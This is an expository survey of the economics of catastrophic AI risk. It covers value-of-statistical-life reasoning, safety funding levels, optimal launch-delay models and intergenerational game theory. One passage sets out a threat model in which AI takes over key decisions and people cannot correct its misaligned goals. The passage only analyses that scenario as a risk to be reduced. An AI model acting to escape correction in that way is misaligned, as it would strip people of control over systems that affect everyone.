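Jones's representative person is about 40, which hides differences of age. His figures imply that each remaining year of life is worth $250,000 ($10 million divided by 40 years). Suppose a 30-year-old has 50 years left and a 70-year-old has 15, and apply the same value to both:

| | 30-year-old | 70-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Value of remaining life | $12.5 million | $3.75 million |
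| Worth of removing a 1% risk of death today | $125,000 | $37,500 |
| Value of life remaining in ten years | $10 million | $1.25 million |
| Worth of removing a 1% risk ten years from now | $100,000 | $12,500 |

A 30-year-old should pay a little over three times as much as a 70-year-old to remove an immediate danger. For a danger ten years away, the ratio is eight to one, because the 70-year-old expects to have lived most of their remaining years by then. Subtracting ten years, as Jones does, is slightly unfair to the 70-year-old, since people who reach 80 can on average expect more than five further years. If the government charged every adult $50,000 to remove the later danger, the 30-year-old would gain $50,000 on balance and the 70-year-old would lose $37,500.

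Charging people in proportion to the years they stand to lose would fix this in theory, but many 30-year-olds don't have $100,000 to contribute, while many 70-year-olds have savings and might gladly pay to protect their grandchildren. Borrowing could let younger people pay later. Children are the hardest case because they have the most years to lose and no income. If a year of life is valued at $250,000, a five-year-old with 75 years left has $18.75 million at stake, but an adult would have to pay any contribution.

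### What governments have paid in practice

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubts that governments value survival as highly as his figures suggest. She compares AI risk with the risk from asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid devastating the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's planetary defence programme has halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which would save about 4,100 lives on average in a population of 340 million. The programme cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life saved, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million.

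Chevalier's estimate of the risk includes smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, and she counts them as though they would kill the whole population. Without them, the cost is about $1.2 million per life, still far below the benchmark. A more serious problem is that a low cost does not prove a low valuation, because NASA may have found an unusually cheap way to reduce the risk. The inference works only if another $3 billion would have bought as much safety as the first, which she assumes for the sake of the calculation.

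Jones's own comparison with Covid-19 gives a similar figure. The United States lost about 4 percent of GDP, or some $3,400 per person, and the disease killed roughly 0.3 percent of the population. If precautions saved as many people as the disease killed, Americans paid about $1.1 million per life saved.

Spending on asteroid defence is low despite public support. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not work on it. She suggests that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of everyone's deaths. Countries can also free-ride, because protection from extinction benefits every country, whoever pays for it. The United States would pay the whole cost of its safety research, but only about 4 percent of the lives saved would be American, since it has about 4 percent of the world's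 people. For a country of five million that values life equally highly, spending $1 billion is in its own interest only if it lowers the risk by at least 1 in 50,000.

Free-riding could be worse with AI, because AI companies and countries make money by taking the risk. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries that need the economic benefits more might speed up theirs. Governments might spend too little because of these obstacles, even if the spending is worth the money to the people it protects.

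### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package of measures is worth its price, rather than what the ideal budget would be, as Jones does. The package would fund vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with only about $10 billion of that going to AI.

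They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so if one occurs, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for ten years at 7 percent. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the benefits to everyone else are ignored.

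These figures are deliberately cautious about the value of life and the discount rate. With values Shulman and Thornley think more realistic ($11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points), the benefits are over twenty times the cost. But the size of the risk reduction is their own judgement, and under the cautious assumptions a reduction of 0.05 points would not justify the cost. They also spread AI risk evenly over a century. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, much more of that risk falls on people alive today, which strengthens their argument.

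They conclude that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, meaning particular concern for humanity's long-term future. They want longtermists to push governments only for measures that pass ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and argue that voters would reject the extreme sacrifices that an impersonal view can require.

Some protections for future people would get little or no money under this standard. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone now living, however much it mattered to their descendants. Measures against dangers in the distant future would also be hard to justify. At a 7 percent discount rate, the $1.27 trillion benefit would be worth about $8 billion today if it came in 75 years. And because the value of a statistical life puts a price only on deaths, these calculations would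 show no loss if people permanently lost control of AI but went on living.

Shulman and Thornley propose adding what citizens would pay for moral reasons to what they would pay for their own safety. If each American gave $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. They also argue that spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports would reduce existential risk only slightly, because the best measures are cheap and would already have funding. Measures also overlap, so one can reduce risk by less when another is in place. Suppose one measure halves the chance of an outbreak and another halves the chance that an outbreak ends civilisation. If the total risk is 1 percent, the first measure cuts it by half a percentage point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point once the second is in place.

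This seems right for pandemics, but less so for AI, where slowing development is one of the main options. A government that counted only living people's interests might end the delay when another year would still greatly improve humanity's long-term chances.

### What the world spends now

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown from about $540 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026, based on the sum of the figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many of those figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because some funders give to others on the list. Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total.

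AI companies publish less about their safety budgets. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety in a sample week in July 2026. The company calls the figure conservative because it leaves out work that helped safety and capability equally. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) imply that Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. Six percent of that is $1.1 billion, but the amount spent on safety was probably well below this because much of the computing power serves customers. This estimate excludes salaries.

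Public programmes are small by comparison. The British government's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 research projects, some of it from OpenAI and other private donors (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing power worth about $50 million a year (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026)). The consultancy McKinsey expects investors to put about $769 billion into AI infrastructure and model architectures in 2026 (The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026)).

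A generous guess for the world's total spending, including the other companies and governments, is $10 billion a year, or about 0.03 percent of US GDP. By Jones's rough calculation, corrected to spread the cost over ten years, the United States alone should spend more than five times as much.

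## Choosing how long to wait: the old, the young and the unborn

Safety research needs time as well as money, and companies or governments can provide that time by postponing the most dangerous step. Some people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from AI will die during the wait, and most of them will be old.

### The risks that growth would justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a social planner should run an AI that makes everyone richer and might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of running it raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. When the planner switches it off, the survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. The planner should carry on until

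(value of a year of life) ÷ (a year's consumption) = (growth rate) ÷ (extinction risk).

The right-hand side is 10 here. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The AI is therefore worth running at first. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption, and the planner should stop running the AI when the left-hand side reaches 10.

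How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, μ. With logarithmic utility (μ = 1), consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three. With μ = 2, the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk from AI is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the planner should never start for either value of μ.

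The planner's discount rate makes no difference in this model, because giving later generations more weight makes both their extra wealth and their possible extinction count for more, and the two effects cancel. Differences in wealth do matter. With μ = 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept up to a 4 percent risk for a year of such growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse even a 1 percent risk.

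In a second model, the planner faces a one-time risk on adopting the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| What AI brings if it succeeds | μ close to 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When μ is above 1, the welfare people can get from consumption is capped, so even unlimited wealth adds little for those who are already comfortable. In the model, the welfare from extra years of life has no such cap. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which justifies a much larger gamble.

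Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With unlimited consumption and μ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future values this growth very highly. The weakness of this result is that the planner must choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people could have the same long lives fifty years later at a much lower risk, a patient planner would wait. Jones himself says that delay may be best while the risk can still fall.

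### Launching now, later or never

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, a launch that kills everyone with probability P raises life expectancy as long as

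(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any P below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − P) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

His next model lets the launch date vary. People die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent a year) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent a year). Safety research cuts the launch risk by the same fraction every year, so that P(t) = P₀e^(−kt). If the launch comes at time t, a person's expected remaining life is

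(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the time they expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This formula gives the following waits:

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
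|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months | 23 months |

Long waits make sense when AI safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, unless the danger is extreme, and only a short wait is needed if progress is very fast.

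Discounting makes people more cautious in this model, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries they hope to gain. At 3 percent a year, the 19 percent threshold in the second row drops to 15 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people have a reason to hurry and the threshold rises to 25 percent. It can't go above 34 percent, however good that life is, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Bostrom also finds that people who value their first extra decades of life more than their later centuries wait longer.

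Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very slow progress after that. For a wide range of starting risks, the best plan is to build the system and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. In many of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. If safety tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

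If ageing were cured without superintelligence, people would lose less by waiting and might accept decades of delay. But Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### A rule for one person

If life after a successful launch would be very long, what matters most to a person is the chance of reaching it. Let m be their yearly risk of death and S(t) the chance that a launch at time t is safe. Their chance of reaching the good outcome is e^(−mt) × S(t), and waiting a little longer increases it as long as

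S′(t)/S(t) > m.

A person should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch is larger than their own risk of dying that year. If another year would raise that chance from 90 to 91 percent, an increase of about 1.1 percent, someone with a 0.5 percent risk of dying that year should wait, and someone with a 5 percent risk should not.

The table applies this rule to round death rates typical of rich countries. The last column accounts for death rates rising with age.

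| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Growth in the chance of a safe launch that justifies a 90-day wait | Longest wait worth making to cut launch risk from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0025% | 23 years |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.025% | 8 years |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.5 years |
| 70 | 2% | 0.5% | 6 months |
| 80 | 5% | 1.2% | 11 weeks |
| 90 | 15% | 3.8% | 4 weeks |

Illness can matter more than age. A 40-year-old with a 50% chance of dying within the year should wait less than a week for the same reduction in risk.

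The rule leaves out discounting, differences in quality of life, and the value of the years people live while they wait. If a successful launch gives people a 1,400-year life, a year of ordinary life is worth about 0.07 percent of that launch. Including this value hardly changes the result for a 70-year-old, but for a 30-year-old it offsets most of the loss from waiting, so the young should be even more patient than the table indicates.

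These figures also show a problem with Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which he derives from an average of 40 remaining years. About 62 million of the world's some 8.2 billion people die each year, which is 0.76 percent, less than a third of his figure. Most deaths come late in life, so far fewer of the people now alive would die during a short delay than his model implies. When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of eight months. With the actual death rate, and allowing for the aging of people now alive, the best wait is nine or ten years. Many of the short delays in his simplest timing model therefore come from assuming that people die at the same rate at every age.

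### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November 2026 proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before an AI company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Neither he nor Bostrom applies the waiting rule to it, but doing so takes only a short calculation.

About 15.3 million people, or 0.19 percent of everyone alive, die in 90 days. A 90-day wait could cause at most that many deaths, since many of these people would die even without it. To offset that many deaths, the wait must raise the chance of a safe launch by about 0.19 percent. With Bostrom's death rate of 1/40 a year, the required increase is 0.62 percent. For a 60-day wait, the two figures are 0.12 and 0.41 percent.

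If the launch risk is 10 percent before the wait, waiting 90 days is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 9.83 percent (9.44 percent at the higher death rate). If the risk is only 1 percent, the wait has to lower it to 0.81 percent, removing nearly a fifth of the danger in three months. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for people who think the launch is dangerous.

Nobody has measured how fast launch risk falls. If the risk starts at 10 percent, waiting 90 days is worth even the greatest loss the delay could cause, provided safety research reduces the risk by at least 7 percent a year. If Bostrom is right that progress would surge once researchers have the finished system, the wait would easily be worthwhile. At a rate of 90 percent a year, the risk would fall from 10 to 5.7 percent in 90 days. The chance of a safe launch would rise by 4.8 percent in relative terms, which would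 justify the wait even for a 90-year-old.

Companies might have to repeat the wait for each much stronger model. Five 90-day waits would delay the final benefits by up to 15 months. To justify that delay, the waits would together have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 0.9 percent. They might do this more easily than one long wait would, since researchers would have a new system to test each time.

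### Whose claim is stronger

Besides the old and the sick, people with poor or miserable lives have a selfish reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour shorter waits.

How long to wait depends partly on who counts as worst off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority. But one could also hold that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life, and that people who may never get that far should have priority. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best wait significantly longer. He rejects it because illness and loneliness seem to be the main things that make old age unattractive, and AI might cure them. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one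 month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but someone can accept this and still think it unfair to risk a child's ordinary lifespan. If a launch carries a 10 percent risk of death, a ten-year-old with 70 years left loses seven years of expected ordinary life, while an 80-year-old with nine years left loses about eleven months. Both stand to gain centuries, so this difference barely affects a calculation of life expectancy. But it matters a lot to anyone who thinks that people have a stronger claim to their first seventy years than to a second or third century.

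Concern for relatives brings the old and the young closer to agreement on how long to wait. Bostrom expects its effects on the total to roughly cancel out, which may be true, since grandparents want more time for their grandchildren's sake and younger people want less for their parents' sake. Take an 80-year-old woman who cares as much about each of two ten-year-old grandchildren as about herself. The annual death rate that matters to her is the average of the three, about 1.7 percent instead of 5 percent. A 90-day wait is then worthwhile for her if it raises the chance of a safe launch by 0.4 percent, a third of what she would require for herself alone. A 40-year-old who cares about an elderly parent would require a larger increase than for himself alone.

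### Objections to the surgery comparison

Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Haggstrom's main complaints in *Full speed ahead!* are that Bostrom ignores consent and replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation about their welfare. Haggstrom suspects that most people would think it mad to risk everyone's death for a chance of living to 1,000, and he regards overriding them for their own good as paternalism. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he does not demand unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban.

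A majority would probably want to wait longer than Bostrom's models suggest, even if everyone voted selfishly. The median person is a little over thirty and has a much lower death rate than the population average, because old people raise the average. To cut launch risk from 10 to 9 percent, a typical 30-year-old should accept a delay of about eight years, while a planner who adds up everyone's life expectancy should accept less than two.

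Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic argues that, on this reading, if a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worth taking, then so is killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because the survivors could have descendants.

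Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the killing would leave people with extremely unequal lives even if they all had the same chance beforehand. These are fair points about the sure killing, but they don't explain why the gamble would be acceptable, and the later models also allow large gambles. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date for living people in those models comes when the risk is still 32 percent. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his own work, where a 10 percent chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people think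 extinction is worse, which would justify more caution.

Bostrom defends the calculation as a study of concern for living people, which he treats as one moral consideration among several. Taken that way, it is useful because it shows how much living people would give up by waiting for the sake of others.

### What a longer wait costs the living

Living people would often give up very little by waiting longer. In the case just mentioned, the best launch date for them is 8.8 years away, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting two more years would reduce that by less than three years and lower the risk of extinction from 32 to 29 percent. Near the best date for the living, the benefit they get from extra safety almost offsets the extra deaths, so a small delay leaves them barely worse off, while later generations get the full benefit of the lower risk.

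Living people could reduce the risk much further with a moderate sacrifice. In this example, if they gave up an average of a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait nearly 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent, half the risk that suits them best. But they would not share the loss equally, because most of it would fall on the people who died during the wait.

For someone who takes the impersonal view and does not discount the future, the relevant risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. The same waiting rule applies, with the background extinction hazard in place of m. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the rule is the same as for the selfish 30-year-old in the table. The unborn therefore have interests in launch timing that are fairly close to those of young adults and far from those of the very old.

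### Whether speed could protect the unborn

The background hazard can also be a reason to move faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that people concerned about humanity's long-term survival should usually welcome faster technological progress.

Suppose the danger comes from living with technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and each level of technology has its own yearly hazard. If a stage has a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the hazard adds up to 5 percent if humanity takes 50 years to get through it, and 2.5 percent if it takes 25. Hurrying through the dangerous stage therefore improves the chance of long-term survival if later technology is safe. A catastrophe is eventually certain if technology never becomes safe, whatever the speed, or if humanity stops for good at a dangerous level.

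To explain why the future might be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so it accepts the dangers of new technology. As it grows rich, it gains less from more consumption and has more to lose, so it spends heavily on safety. If μ is above 1 and safety spending is effective enough, the hazard rises at first and later falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

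The argument assumes, among other things, that all technologies speed up together, including those that provide protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops from positive to zero. The argument also assumes that governments respond to danger reasonably well, or at least start to do so eventually. If AI development speeds up while safety research and regulation keep their old pace, the first assumption fails and the second may fail too.

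The danger may also come from the act of introducing a technology, as it would with a one-time launch of superintelligence. If doubling the speed exactly doubles the yearly hazard, the total risk stays the same, because the danger is twice as intense but lasts half as long. If the hazard more than doubles, speed does harm. The threshold is much higher when an ideal planner is already spending on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, doubling the pace would then do harm only if it multiplied the hazard, before any extra precautions, by more than 32. They warn against relying on this part of the model, which assumes that one safety effort can protect against many simultaneous dangers at no extra cost.

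Their main result fits the waiting rule. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay lowers later generations' chance of existing by about 1 percent, so it is worth making only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 1 percent. This is a good reason not to delay AI for ever, but not a reason to skip a delay during which the launch is quickly becoming safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an earlier version of the argument in 2020. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses it and draws a more cautious lesson from the same family of models. Societies in these models put more weight on safety as they grow richer, so safety may already deserve more attention than faster growth, other things being equal.

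### When the danger comes after the boom

A successful launch might not end the danger. Growiec and Prettner describe catastrophe as a chain of events. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, there is still a probability p₄ that people cannot correct the AI when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The total probability of disaster is

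p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is one half, the total risk of disaster is 19 percent, and a third of that comes from the delayed kind.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how long extinction would have to be delayed for a planner to prefer an AI boom that is certain to end in it over ordinary growth. With growth of 30 percent a year and μ = 1.5, the delay would have to be 118 years at a discount rate of 5 percent, 196 years at 3 percent and over 3,500 years at 0.2 percent. Everyone who died in that extinction would be unborn when the planner decides. If extinction would come immediately, the planner who discounts at 3 percent would accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of it.

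These results make the planner look unreasonably cautious because of how the model values life. The figures correspond to starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, as if a person could live on about a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using his value and changing nothing else raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent and brings the acceptable date of extinction forward from 196 years to about 63.

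Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that grows with the economy, for instance through pollution or new weapons that the AI does nothing to control. If the extinction hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.03 percentage points every year, humanity lasts 72 years on average. The chance of extinction is about 13 percent within 30 years and 70 percent within 90. A 60-year-old could expect to benefit from the boom and die of old age, while a child born thirty years into it would face a hazard that starts at nearly 1 percent a year and keeps rising.

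## Predicting what happens when each generation decides for itself

Identifying the best launch date is of little use if nobody can hold later decision-makers to it. The people in charge in 2060 can reverse a decision made in 2030, and those deciding in 2030 know this. Economists use game theory to study such situations, where each player's best choice depends on what the others will do.

### Saving as a game between generations

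*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) treats national saving as a game in which each generation cares about its descendants but more about itself. Suppose parents give their child's welfare a quarter as much weight as their own and their grandchild's an eighth, with the weight halving each generation after that. To them, the grandchild matters half as much as the child. But the child follows the same rule and gives the grandchild only a quarter of the weight it gives itself, so it saves less than its parents would like.

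If utility is logarithmic and capital earns a constant return, each generation in this example saves a third of its output. Yet all of them, including the first, would be better off if everyone had to save 40 percent. The committee that awarded Phelps the Nobel Prize (2006) explained that having to save more is bad for a generation taken alone, but knowing that its descendants must do the same can more than make up for it. The same could be true of AI safety, if people would spend more on it when they knew their successors would keep up the effort.

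However, binding later generations does not always help them. In Phelps and Pollak's model, generations never overlap. *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2014) lets them overlap, and assumes that the young care about their descendants but not about people who are already old. A government that answers to both groups then gives too little weight to what the old consume today, which favours saving. If this effect is strong enough, a government that could bind its successors would commit them to slower growth, at the expense of people born later.

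### A technology that may or may not be dangerous

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, studies a game about technologies that could cause a catastrophe, and gives AI as an example. Each generation is young for one period and old for the next. In every period, the young decide whether to use the technology. If they use it, they get a benefit s and the old get nothing.

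The technology is either safe or dangerous, and nobody knows which. If it is dangerous, each use has a probability λ of causing a catastrophe that lowers each living person's welfare by 1 unit. In the main version of the model, the damage lasts one period. Pitsuwan assumes that λ is larger than s, so nobody would use a technology they knew to be dangerous, and a single catastrophe ends its use.

Let p be the probability that people give to the technology being dangerous. If a generation uses it and nothing goes wrong, p falls to

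p′ = p(1 − λ)/(1 − pλ).

With λ = 0.5, a belief of 30 percent falls to 18 percent after one safe use, 10 percent after two and 5 percent after three. If nobody uses the technology, p doesn't change, because people in this model learn only from use.

A young generation's expected payoff is

(s − pλ)a − β(1 − pλa)p′λa′.

Here a is 1 if the generation uses the technology and 0 if it does not, and a′ is the next generation's choice. The discount factor β is the weight of the next period relative to this one. The first part of the formula is the benefit minus the expected loss now. The rest is the loss the generation can expect in old age if the next generation uses the technology.

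Pitsuwan gives formulas but no numerical example, so the numbers below are new calculations from them, using s = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.9. They are illustrations, not estimates for AI. If a period lasts thirty years, a discount factor β of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.35 percent a year.

### Why the next generation matters

A catastrophe hurts the old as much as the young, but the young count only their own loss. If they considered only the current period, they would use the technology whenever p was below s/λ, or 20 percent. If they also counted the loss to the old, they would use it only when p was below 10 percent.

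The young also have a selfish reason not to use the technology, because each safe use makes the next generation more willing to use it. Suppose p is 18 percent and later generations will use the technology only if p is at most 14 percent. Using it now is worth 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 to the young. But a safe use would lower p to 10 percent, so the next generation would use it too, and today's young would face an expected loss of 0.04 in old age. That loss outweighs the gain from using it now, so they do better not to use it.

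People can also take a risk because they expect the next generation to take it anyway. Suppose p is 30 percent and later generations will use the technology as long as their belief is no higher than 36 percent, whatever today's young do. If the young abstain, they face an expected loss of 0.135 in old age. If they go ahead, they face an expected loss of 0.05 now, but their expected loss in old age halves to about 0.068, because a catastrophe now would stop the next generation from taking the same risk. Their total expected loss is 0.118, which is less than 0.135, so they go ahead, although they would have refused if nobody came after them.

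What a generation does therefore depends on what it expects of its successors. Pitsuwan looks for equilibria, meaning rules that no generation wants to break if it expects all later ones to follow them. In every equilibrium in which all generations follow the same rule, they use the technology up to some threshold of p and not beyond. The threshold can lie anywhere in a range. Its upper end is

s/(λ(1 − βλ)),

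and its lower end is the larger of

s/(λ(1 + β(1 − λ))) and s(1 − λ)/(λ(1 − s)).

The model does not predict which threshold in the range people will settle on. If everyone knows which generation will decide last, the range shrinks to the single value s/λ, or 20 percent here. The last generation has no successor, so it considers only its own period. The generation before it then does best by using the same threshold, and so on back to the present.

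### Where the generations stop and where a planner would

A social planner counts the losses of both young and old, and values what later generations learn from early use. For a temporary catastrophe, the planner's threshold is

(s/λ) × (1 − β + βλ)/(2(1 − β) + βs).

Pitsuwan also considers an irreversible catastrophe, after which everyone loses 1 unit in every later period. The generations' formulas still work if we replace s with s/(1 + β) and β with β/(1 + β), because a young generation now suffers the damage twice. In the example, the new values are 0.0526 and 0.474. In the planner's formula, 2(1 − β) becomes 2.

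| Highest belief in danger at which people use the technology | Temporary catastrophe | Irreversible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Generations, lower end of the range | 0.1/(0.5 × 1.45) = 0.14 | 0.0526/(0.5 × 1.237) = 0.09 |
| Generations, upper end of the range | 0.1/(0.5 × 0.55) = 0.36 | 0.0526/(0.5 × 0.763) = 0.14 |
| Planner | 0.2 × 0.55/0.29 = 0.38 | 0.2 × 0.55/2.09 = 0.05 |

(The other candidate for the lower end is smaller in both columns, at 0.11 and 0.06.)

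So the generations are too cautious if the catastrophe is temporary and too bold if it is irreversible. For the planner, using a safe technology for ever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If the technology is dangerous, each use is worth 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.9 on average and has a 50 percent chance of leading to another, which adds up to −1.64 after discounting. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, going ahead is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 1 is more than p × 1.64, or when p is below 38 percent. With an irreversible catastrophe, the two living generations lose 2 units in every period for ever, worth 20 in total, so the −1.64 becomes −18 and the limit on p drops to one in nineteen, or about 5 percent.

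In the temporary case, the planner's willingness to take risks leaves the earliest people worse off in expectation. At a belief of 30 percent, young and old together can expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and about 0.07 in the second. People in the third period roughly break even, and those from the fourth onwards gain. The planner is in effect using people in the first two periods to test the technology for everyone who comes later, and selfish generations may well refuse.

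For a temporary catastrophe, whether the generations are too bold or too cautious also depends on the discount rate. With these values of s and λ, one of the generations' possible thresholds matches the planner's if β is between 0.57 and 0.89 (a yearly discount rate between about 1.9 and 0.4 percent). At higher rates the generations are always too bold, and at lower rates they are always too cautious. A planner who gives more weight to later generations is more willing to experiment and, as β approaches 1, would try anything not certain to be dangerous.

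The reverse happens when the catastrophe is irreversible. More weight on later generations lowers the planner's threshold, from 10 percent when β is close to 0 to under 5 percent when β is close to 1. The generations are too bold at every discount rate, and Pitsuwan's formulas imply that the same holds for every permitted value of s and λ. The irreversible case is the relevant one for a danger like the loss of control over AI, so the model gives little support to the worry that excessive caution will deprive descendants of the technology.

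Pitsuwan concludes that generations no longer rush to go first when the damage is irreversible, because the top of their range is below s/λ. But s/λ leaves out the damage that a generation would suffer in its own old age. A generation that counted that damage, and had no successors to worry about, would stop at 0.0526/0.5, or 10.5 percent. The range in the table extends to 14 percent, so generations still rush to some extent.

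### Sharing power between young and old

Since the young ignore the harm to the old, an obvious remedy is to give the old a say. Pitsuwan lets both groups vote and writes π for the young's share of political power. For a temporary catastrophe, the earlier formulas then give the generations' thresholds, with πs in place of s and πβ in place of β.

When the young and the old have equal power, they always use the technology less than the planner would. The vote makes them consider the harm to the old, but nobody represents the later generations who would learn from the experiment. At a discount factor of 0.9, equal power lowers the range from 14–36 percent to 8–13 percent, while the planner would still go to 38 percent. If the old had all the power, they would never allow the technology.

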